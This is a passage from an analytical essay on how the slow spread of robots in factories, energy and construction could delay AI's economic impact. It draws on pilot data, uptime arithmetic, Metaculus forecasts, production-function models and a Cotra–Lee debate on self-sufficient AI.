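Poor transfer is harder to make up for. If a robot cannot handle a new bracket, running it overnight does not help, and someone has to record more demonstrations or adjust the software. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, humanoids from Leju Robotics needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. At 40 seconds per grasp, that is almost 170 hours of practice. The robots learned to handle just over ten types of part, with inner diameters from 80 to 120 millimetres. That much practice is easily justified in a factory that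 makes the same bearings for years, but not for a plumbing contractor who meets different fittings every week.

The best recent evidence on how well robots transfer their skills to new settings comes from homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. In this test, which Figure ran itself, that data greatly improved transfer. But the robots still failed in nearly half the trials, and mistakes with a gas pipe are more serious than mistakes with a towel.

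Rivière and Denain found similar signs of progress in Physical Intelligence's robots, which folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. For most of the other tasks, nobody had shown any transfer to new objects or settings. So a newer result on one trained task does little to change their conclusion, even if the success rate is high.

Most of the evidence on what robots can do comes from companies that sell them, because independent tests are expensive. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* says that testers need either large simulations or real robots, and that someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. In RoboArena, a benchmark in which volunteers compare pairs of robot policies, some teams often failed to finish the evaluations they had taken on.

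### Robots in factories

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That brought the number in use to 5 million.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
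| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

The United States installs about 30 new robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. Most of these robots are scripted rather than autonomous. The federation expects installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is far slower than the surge in demand that some forecasts of rapid robot production assume.

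Few humanoids work in factories. The federation counted around 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use (The Business Times, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Research firms' estimates are higher, partly because the federation leaves out consumer robots. Many of the 7,000 went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers, among the first to try humanoids, had only single-digit or low double-digit numbers in their plants.

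The best-known trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two Figure 02 humanoids picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where Assembly Magazine reports that a conventional robot arm welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the results of the 11-month project: over 1,250 hours of operation, more than 90,000 parts, and a contribution to more than 30,000 cars. The robots ran ten-hour shifts on weekdays once they were fully in service:

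1,250 hours ÷ 10 hours a shift = 125 shifts

90,000 parts ÷ 125 shifts = 720 parts a shift

Figure aimed for a welding cycle of at most 84 seconds, correct placement of more than 99% of parts per shift, and no human interventions, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. A robot could misplace seven parts a shift and still meet the placement target, but it would have to correct those parts itself to meet the intervention target as well. Figure's list of highlights doesn't include the number of interventions, though heise online reports only a few hardware failures.

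The averages are a poor measure of the robots' top speed. At three parts per car, the robots averaged about 150 seconds per car, well over the 84-second target, but they may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, or Figure may have added up the hours of both robots. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that carmakers almost never publish direct comparisons with human cycle times, and that the robots repeated one operation while people nearby switched between jobs.

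BMW evidently found the trial useful enough to continue. The newer Figure 03 is now due to take mixed parts out of large containers and sort them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them (TimesLIVE, *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants*, 2026). This is a harder test because the parts arrive unsorted.

At ZhaoFeng, 15 Leju humanoids now work in routine production. Over a year they ran for about 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At 40 seconds each, 60,000 parts take about 670 hours, or about 45 hours per robot if all 15 were there from the start. The robots are useful for learning how to run humanoids in a factory, but they have not yet replaced much labour.

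Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker. This figure is more credible than most company figures because it makes the product look worse. UBTech aims for 80% by 2027. An analyst quoted by Jacobs regards many Chinese deployments as demonstrations, and many depend on state funding.

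Other carmakers are still at an early stage. Renault wants to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027, and Hyundai plans to start using Boston Dynamics' Atlas in 2028. They are turning to humanoids mainly because most car plants were designed around people, and rebuilding them for conventional automation often costs more than the machines. But Stanford University notes that other kinds of robot can do many of these jobs more effectively, and Centrum.cz found no published evidence that humanoids on a production line pay for themselves.

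### How reliable is reliable enough?

Uptime is the share of time a machine is able to work. In a plant that runs day and night for a 30-day month, or 720 hours, each percentage point of uptime equals 7.2 hours.

| Uptime | Downtime in a month | Share of time that a line of 20 such machines runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 82% |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 98% |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 99.8% |

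The figures in the last column hold if the machines fail independently and any failure stops the whole line. They explain why a customer might demand 99.99% from a robot that does a simple job. Factories can reduce the effect by keeping extra parts between stations, so that the next machine can keep working during a short stop, but this takes up space and ties up money.

Short trials cannot establish 99.99% uptime. If each repair took half an hour, a robot with that uptime could break down only once every 5,000 hours, or about once in seven months of continuous work. Figure's whole project at BMW lasted 1,250 hours, a quarter of that. A few hardware failures in that time would be a good result for a new machine, but a supplier that had promised 99.99% uptime would have missed its target.

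Factories also need robots with a high success rate, because a robot can be running and still get the job wrong. Xiaomi's humanoid loaded nuts successfully 90.2% of the time during a three-hour run in March 2026. By July the company claimed 98%, compared with about 99% for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). At one nut every 76 seconds, an eight-hour shift has 379 cycles, so the robot would fail almost eight times and a person almost four. Xiaomi has not disclosed how many interventions the robot needed or how long each failure took to fix. It reported a 90% success rate for two newer tasks, sorting flexible console panels and stacking empty containers.

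The cost of these failures depends on who has to deal with them. Suppose that ZhaoFeng's 15 robots worked without a break, took 37.5 seconds per part, and failed 2% of the time:

15 robots × 96 parts an hour × 0.02 = 29 failures an hour

If a person needed two minutes to clear each failure, clearing them would be a full-time job. At their present speed the 15 robots do the work of six people, so with one attendant the factory would save five workers at a time. With 99.9% success, the attendant would be busy for three minutes an hour and could look after hundreds of robots. Higher reliability therefore matters most to firms that want large fleets. The calculation underestimates robots that can retry by themselves and overestimates those whose mistakes damage the product.

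### Robots in energy

Energy companies already pay for inspection robots. Rivière and Denain list power lines, underwater pipelines and boiler interiors among the places robots work. Flyability's Elios 3, a $29,000 drone that can bump into walls without crashing, flies through boilers and cooling towers without satellite navigation and produces 3D scans. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater vehicle from Advanced Navigation, films pipes and cables down to 300 metres and can replace divers on some jobs.

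These robots succeed partly because they do not have to touch anything. A drone can still photograph a cracked insulator when it is 10 centimetres off course, while a gripper with the same error would miss a bolt. Rivière and Denain rate underwater inspection as production deployment. They found no official reliability figures, but infer from several years of commercial use that reliability is well above 99%. The manufacturer's claim that Hydrus cuts the cost of some tasks by up to 75% is also unverified. Batteries limit Hydrus and most long-endurance drones to about two hours.

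Inspection robots collect thousands of pictures, and an AI model can check them for rust or loose fittings without anyone climbing a tower. Repairs are harder to automate. Replacing an insulator means supporting a heavy wire, removing old fasteners and fitting new ones, often in wind and near dangerous voltages. Robots and AI therefore shorten the search for faults, but a crew still has to fix them.

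Power-line crews may get some of the benefit of robots even if the robots aren't autonomous. A worker who steers an insulated arm from the ground can stay away from live wires, which would make the job safer and perhaps allow more repairs without shutting off the power. Remote control would do little to ease the shortage of line workers, because each arm would still need someone who knows the work.

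Solar farms suit robots better than most energy projects do. A 100-megawatt farm needs about 180,000 550-watt panels, set in long rows of nearly identical frames. To drive a post, a machine mostly has to be in the right place and keep the post straight. Laying a panel takes more care because the robot has to line up a large sheet of glass with the clamps that hold it, on uneven ground. Plugging in and tying up the cables behind the panel is the hardest part to automate, for the same reasons that cables are hard to handle in a computer case.

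The Italian company Comau has a patented "mobile factory" that installs solar trackers, the frames that turn panels towards the sun, in the field. This description comes from a photo caption published by the International Federation of Robotics (2026). The caption gives no installation rate or failure count, so it is evidence that the machine exists but not that it saves labour. The idea is still sensible, because the machine carries a small, controlled workplace along the row, where the robot can do much the same thing each time while the ground outside changes.

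### Robots in construction

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks, none of them on a building site. They describe current construction robots as mostly specialised machines for single steps, such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying. Their criteria still help show which construction jobs robots are likely to do first.

Layout should be one of the easiest construction jobs for a robot. Before a crew puts up walls or drills holes, someone has to mark the positions on the floor, traditionally with a tape measure and chalk line. A small wheeled robot can do this by driving across the concrete and printing the plan. It has to track its position precisely, but it barely touches anything, and a person can check the lines before the next crew starts. Its main problems are debris, puddles and stacks of material. Layout is only a small part of the work on a building, so the main gain may be fewer mistakes.

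Autonomous excavation has a strong precedent in mining. Caterpillar, Komatsu and other companies have deployed thousands of self-driving haul trucks, which work continuously with little human oversight. Remote mines suit these trucks because the owner controls the roads and can keep other people away. Digging is harder than hauling, since soil resists the bucket and may hide rocks. But an excavator can take another scoop if the first one falls short, and an error of a few centimetres often does not matter in a large pit. A machine that digs reservoirs well may still be unfit for a city street, where the same error could damage a gas main.

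Bricklaying is repetitive and uses nearly identical bricks, but a building site is less regular than a factory. Mortar changes as it dries, wind moves a long robot arm, and the wall has to meet window frames that another crew may have set slightly out of line. A robot can save the most on long, plain walls. People still load the bricks and finish the corners and openings, so a contractor who counts only bricks laid per hour will overestimate the saving.

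Finishing drywall is easier to automate than hanging it. To hang a board, a robot has to carry a large, fragile sheet through a half-built room, cut holes for sockets and hold the sheet against the frame while it drives the screws. To finish the boards, a robot sprays or spreads compound over the joints and sands the surface smooth. The wall stays still during this work, the robot can scan it first, and a thin patch can have another coat. The robot still has to control the pressure of the sander, and someone has to move it from room to room.

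Automating single steps would help, but only in proportion to the labour they use. Suppose that layout, digging, bricklaying and drywall finishing each took 5% of the hours on a project and that robots did all four without any help. People would then do 80% of the original work:

output per worker-hour = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the original

A 25% gain would be remarkable for construction, and Rivière and Denain would count even this as major progress. But it would be far from enough to transform the industry. To do that, robots would also have to do much of the wiring, plumbing and fitting, where both precision and transfer matter.

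### Arranging the site around the robot

How soon each industry can use robots depends heavily on how far the owner can adapt the site to them and how often a robot repeats the same job. Suppose preparing the workplace and adapting a robot to one task costs $50,000. The number of panels comes from the calculation above, and the other two counts are invented.

| Site | Repetitions of the task | Set-up cost per repetition |
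|---|---|---|
| Factory station, one year | 300,000 parts | $0.17 |
| 100-megawatt solar farm | 180,000 panels | $0.28 |
| Building with 60 flats | 1,200 pipe joints | $42 |

A solar farm is much closer to a factory than to a block of flats, because the developer can order one type of panel, level the access tracks and have each pallet delivered to the right row. In an old substation, by contrast, the equipment may date from several decades, the crew often has to work around parts that stay in service, and the layout differs from that of the next substation. Robots could therefore be building solar farms years before they can repair the grid.

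Factory owners have the most control over a robot's working conditions, because they can fence off the robot, keep the lighting constant and design the product so that a machine can assemble it. But their control is not complete. At ZhaoFeng, oil on the floor, people walking past and changes in the light made the work harder than it had been in the laboratory, and engineers had to keep adding data from the production line.

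Builders have less control over a site, since several firms share it and it keeps changing. They could use more standard parts, but they cannot make every bathroom the same shape. Robots that transferred their skills better to new settings would help builders more than they would help a car plant. If preparing a robot for a new building cost only $500, the preparation cost per pipe joint would fall from $42 to 42 cents, while the car plant would save less than 17 cents a part.

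## How dependence on robots changes forecasts

A forecast that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people) will arrive in 2030 may cover only work done at a computer. If so, anyone estimating when robots will wire substations has to add the number of years robots will lag behind that AI. If the forecast already covers physical work, adding those years would count them twice.

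### What the forecasts cover

Several well-known forecasts leave out physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even with this definition, the median expert chose 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could take over all the programming at an AI company. Erdil's forecast of 2045 is for remote work.

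A forecaster can predict a late date without being pessimistic about robots. Erdil told Patel that people underestimate how much a job involves. Travel agents, for instance, spend only a small part of their time booking flights. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish a newly released video game that had no guides online.

By August 2026, AI had come closer to passing Besiroglu's test. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, although the internet is full of advice on both. In the card game Slay the Spire, AI agents with specially designed software won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a harder one. The test doesn't involve robots, so AI could pass it and bring Besiroglu's forecast forward without any change on building sites.

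Even forecasts that include physical work can differ greatly because of their wording. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, researchers gave a median date of 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to explain except by the wording. If someone estimates how long robotics will delay automation by subtracting one forecast from another, the result could also be partly an effect of wording.

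### Comparing two AGI questions

The forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions of when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and when the first "general" one will, and only the criteria for the second require a robot.

An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests for a single AI system. The system has to pass for a person in conversation, score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences, and beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It also has to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

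The stronger question requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions written for people. It also includes a longer conversation test with images and sound, a broad exam, and a set of programming problems.

| Question | Median in June 2026 | Median in October 2026 | Range in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 June 2028 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
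| First general AI | February 2033 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Gap between medians | 4.6 years | 3.2 years | |

The model car probably accounts for much of the gap, because frontier models already do well on exams and programming problems. The longer conversation test may also account for some of it. The two questions also have different groups of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900 people.

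The forecast date for weakly general AI may be late for reasons unrelated to ability. In October, the forecast range began in September, so forecasters thought a qualifying system might already exist. They may have been waiting for someone to run the tests, one of which refers to a chatbot contest that is no longer held. If so, the true gap in ability is longer than 3.2 years.

Both dates moved earlier between the June and October copies of Metaculus, and the date for general AI moved almost three times as far. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, for example after seeing Astra control an arm, or they may expect AI to speed up progress in everything.

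These forecasts may not be consistent with each other. On another of the site's questions, 357 forecasters expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. That would be in January 2030, ten months before the median date for an AI that can assemble a model car. The more likely explanation seems to be that different groups of people gave inconsistent answers, though an AI far more intelligent than people might still have trouble handling small parts.

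Forecasters on Metaculus also do not expect AGI to transform the economy immediately. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, which would double output in about ten years. Binder's model has doubling times of one to three years. Only 35 people answered the Metaculus question, but their median suggests they expect something to slow AI's effect on production.

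### Forecasts about robots

It is more direct to ask about the robots themselves. Denain and Rivière published a series of robotics questions with Metaculus in April 2026. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae*, a page that includes the announcement of the series, gives these estimates from October 2026:

| What robots can do on their own | Estimated date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Build IKEA furniture | 21 November 2029 | 32 |
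| Build a personal computer | 12 February 2030 | 23 |
| Build a small house | August 2032 | 16 |

The furniture date is less than four years after Rivière and Denain placed that task at the lowest of their five levels, so these forecasters expect fast progress. The computer date has also moved six months earlier in four months. In June it was 13 August 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

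The house question is the most useful one for construction. Its forecast date is about five years after the median for weakly general AI, which gives a rough estimate of how much longer robots will take to acquire the skill. But only 16 people contributed to the forecast. The titles of the other two questions specify commercially available robots, while the house question requires only general-purpose ones, so a research team's demonstration might meet its criteria. A robot that built one house on a flat, dry plot might also be unable to build another.

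On Metaculus, 112 forecasters give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video will be commercially available before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Another group gives a 60% chance that a company or government will start a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Starting such a project before robots are skilled enough for most jobs would shorten the later wait for factories.

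### How much output can grow with human hands

AI could change the economy a great deal before robots take over physical work. How much depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which economists often build into a formula called a constant-elasticity production function. Suppose that cognitive and physical work matter equally, and measure both as multiples of today's amounts:

output = (½ × C^r + ½ × P^r)^(1 ÷ r)

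r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

C is cognitive work and P is physical work. With today's amounts, both are 1 and so is output. If AI supplies unlimited cognitive work while physical work stays at 1, and the elasticity is below 1, then r is negative and the term with C shrinks to nothing. Output then approaches a ceiling:

highest output = 2^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the cognitive work | 100 times the cognitive work | Unlimited cognitive work |
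|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.2, AI could add only about a fifth to output, however capable it became. At 0.5, output could at most double, an increase that would take 35 years at 2% annual growth. At 0.8, the ceiling is 16 times today's output, but even a hundredfold increase in cognitive work would raise output only fivefold. At an elasticity of 1 or more, enough cognitive work could in principle raise output without limit, even if physical work never increased.

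An elasticity of 1 or more is hard to believe for most construction. Better drawings can save some labour, but workers or machines still have to lift the roof beams. The elasticity also depends on how much time people have to adjust. A contractor who gets unlimited free engineering advice today still needs the same number of electricians tomorrow. Over ten years, the contractor could switch to prefabricated wiring, and manufacturers could design connectors that take half as long to fit.

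The weights matter too. If physical work had a weight of 80% in construction, the ceilings would be much lower:

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling with 50% physical work | Ceiling with 80% physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.25× |
| 0.8 | 16× | 2.4× |

AI could thus transform the economy as a whole, through software, medicine and finance, while changing construction much less. Correct forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI and of cheap houses could therefore be decades apart.

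Cheap cognitive work also makes physical work more valuable. If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling physical work would raise output by a third today, but would double output once cognitive work is unlimited. In a competitive market, an hour of physical work would then earn four times as much as before. This would give firms a much stronger reason to buy robots and draw people out of offices into the trades.

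People could raise output further in the meantime. If AI guidance tripled the manual work they could do, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would reach six times today's level without any robots. Tripling is well below the tenfold estimate for AI-directed human labour. The date of transformative AI therefore depends on how large a change counts as transformative, since a doubling might need only cognitive AI but a 20-fold increase would probably need robots.

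### Published estimates of partial automation

Economists and AI researchers have made similar calculations with more detailed models. In *The economic consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett estimated that an AI able to do all remote work could multiply American output roughly two- to tenfold, with people still doing the rest. With the equal weights used above, a doubling corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 and a tenfold gain to about 0.77. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody can measure in advance.

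GATE, a model that Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, divides the economy into many tasks instead of two kinds of work. AI can take over a task once training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, passes a threshold, and the tasks still done by people limit output. The model does not separately track the stock of robots or the work of building them. A user could represent physical tasks by giving them high thresholds, but the delay would then depend on training compute and leave out the time needed to make motors and gears. GATE is therefore better suited to studying cognitive automation than to estimating how long a shortage of robots would delay growth.

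The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make a far more cautious forecast in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call bottleneck tasks "weak links". In their model, which they fit to the history of automation in the United States, growth speeds up slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

These results don't contradict Barnett's, because he asks what would happen if AI could already do all remote work, while Jones and Tonetti ask how fast automation would spread if it continued roughly as it has. Their estimate is too low if AI takes over cognitive work much faster than machines took over earlier tasks, as recent progress suggests. Even then, the weak links would remain, because faster cognitive automation brings an economy to its physical limits sooner but doesn't by itself remove them.

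### Adding up the lags

A forecast of when AI will transform physical industries starts with the date cognitive AI arrives, then adds time for robots to become skilled, for factories to make them, and for firms to put them to work. The numbers below are invented, except those for building factories, but they show which delays matter most.

Suppose that AI can do nearly all cognitive work at the start of 2030, and that robots need three more years to become skilled at most manual jobs. Building enough factories and parts plants to make 10 million robots a year also takes three years, as in the more optimistic part of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. Output then doubles every year:

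| Year of mass production | Robots made | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 2 | 20 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 40 million | 70 million |
| 4 | 80 million | 150 million |

The total passes 100 million in the fourth year. That is about five times the number of Americans in production, construction and repair jobs. If firms need two years after delivery to train staff, rearrange their sites and satisfy safety inspectors, and each stage waits for the one before, the lag is:

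3 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 12 years

The 100 million robots would then be at work by the start of 2042.

Some of these stages can overlap. Companies could build factories while robots are still learning, as Tesla has begun to do with Optimus. This is risky, because a robot that turns out to need different hands could make part of the production line useless. If investors took that risk, only the slower of the two stages would count:

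lag = longer of skill and factories + production + adoption

3 + 4 + 2 = 9 years

Adoption can overlap with production too. Regulators can write safety rules before the robots arrive, and firms that install the first robots can teach others how to use later ones. But no firm can use a robot before it is built, and few will buy robots in large numbers until the robots can do the job.

The next table starts from the nine-year case and changes one assumption at a time.

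| Change | Lag | 100 million robots at work by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 years | start of 2039 |
| Robots become skilled in 1 year | 9 years | start of 2039 |
| Robots become skilled in 10 years | 16 years | start of 2046 |
| Factory building waits until robots are skilled | 12 years | start of 2042 |
| Makers produce 1 million robots in the first year | 12 years | start of 2042 |
| Output doubles every two years | 10 years | start of 2040 |
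| Adoption takes 6 months | 7.5 years | mid-2037 |
| Adoption takes 10 years | 17 years | start of 2047 |

Making robots skilled sooner saves no time here unless factories also start earlier, because nobody could make the robots in large numbers yet. But a long delay in robots' skill pushes the forecast back by almost the full length of the delay. Production matters less than the attention it gets suggests. Even if makers began with a tenth as many robots, doubling the number each year would make up the difference in about three years.

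That result depends on growth continuing. Denain and Rivière note that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government money and wartime urgency. Robots with simpler bodies might arrive sooner. Their central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. These robots would help inspect power plants but would be much less useful for wiring them.

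A fleet of 100 million is also an arbitrary target. One country or industry could change earlier if it bought most of the first robots. There would already be 30 million robots by the end of the second year of mass production.

The date for cognitive AI may also move. In Planned Obsolescence's August 2026 review, AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than the January predictions implied. If progress towards the 2030 milestone had been that much faster since the start of 2026, the milestone would arrive roughly a year early. Robots would also arrive a year early if their skill depended on better AI. If it depended on years of recorded work, their date would stay the same and the lag between AI and robots would grow by a year. A longer lag can therefore result from faster progress in AI, even if progress in robotics has not slowed.

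### When AI could do without people

In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about a much later milestone. Cotra works at METR, which measures AI capabilities, and writes Planned Obsolescence. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. The milestone is "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and grow in number even if every human died.

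| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | more likely than not | very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | no figure given | less than 10% |
| Median | under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | no figure given | 10% to 20% |

Cotra thinks humanoids are of little use today mainly because of their "brains", and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing bodies far more useful. She expects robots to learn many physical skills at about the same time, as language models did with writing essays, holding conversations and programming because developers trained them on a very broad range of examples. She also expects companies to automate cognitive and physical work in parallel, so she doesn't simply add the two delays together.

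Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. He contrasts a human worker, who can last for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Living tissue heals itself, and he doubts that anyone knows how to manufacture something similar. Once a robot with all the necessary abilities exists, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. If those 10 to 20 years replaced the six years for production and adoption in the example above, the lag would be 13 to 23 years.

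Repairs could take up a lot of labour. Suppose each robot breaks down once a week and takes a person two hours to fix. One mechanic working 40 hours a week could look after 20 robots, so 100 million robots would need 5 million mechanics. If they broke down once a year, about 100,000 mechanics would be enough. Robots that can repair each other would reduce the number further, but they would first have to learn to do repairs, which require dexterity.

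Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production doubled each year. Lee accepts that manufacturing becomes predictable once it starts to scale up, but he doesn't accept that reliability becomes predictable too. He points out that Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

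Current production is just about compatible with Cotra's date. If makers ship 54,000 humanoids in 2026, in line with the first nine months, and annual shipments then double every year, the cumulative total will pass 100 million in 2036. But most of today's humanoids do little useful work, so Lee could reasonably answer that the trend Cotra wants to extrapolate has not begun.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because the thousands of people who know the settings and faults of particular machines would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge, since demand for chips makes that profitable, and that more capable AI could recover the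 rest by reading and experimenting. Her answer is stronger for chips than for the obscure parts and materials that chip factories buy, because automating their production would be less profitable.

Cotra also considers a route that needs no humanoids. Superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. Nothing comparable exists yet, so there is no trend to test either opinion against.

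Lee and Cotra are closer on what could happen before self-sufficiency. Lee thinks AI-directed human labour could in principle sustain a whole society at least a decade before robots can do everything people do. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile or in the crawl space under a house when a robot gets stuck. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots.

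Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and expand the whole system, so his 50-year median doesn't mean that AI will take 50 years to transform construction. If each person then did only the remaining 1% to 5%, the same workforce could produce 20 to 100 times as much. That would easily transform manufacturing, energy and construction, even though AI still depended on people. But a gain that large would require the remaining work to be spread conveniently among those people, and Lee's example of the mine in Chile suggests it would not be.

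Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Cotra wants measurements of how fast robotic hands are improving, and asks whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. She would move her forecast dates later if general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next few years. She also wants someone to map every step of making chips and electricity, count the people involved and track how the number changes. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people.

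Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. If that number rose rapidly, he would move his forecast dates earlier, even if the robots were mediocre. He suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.
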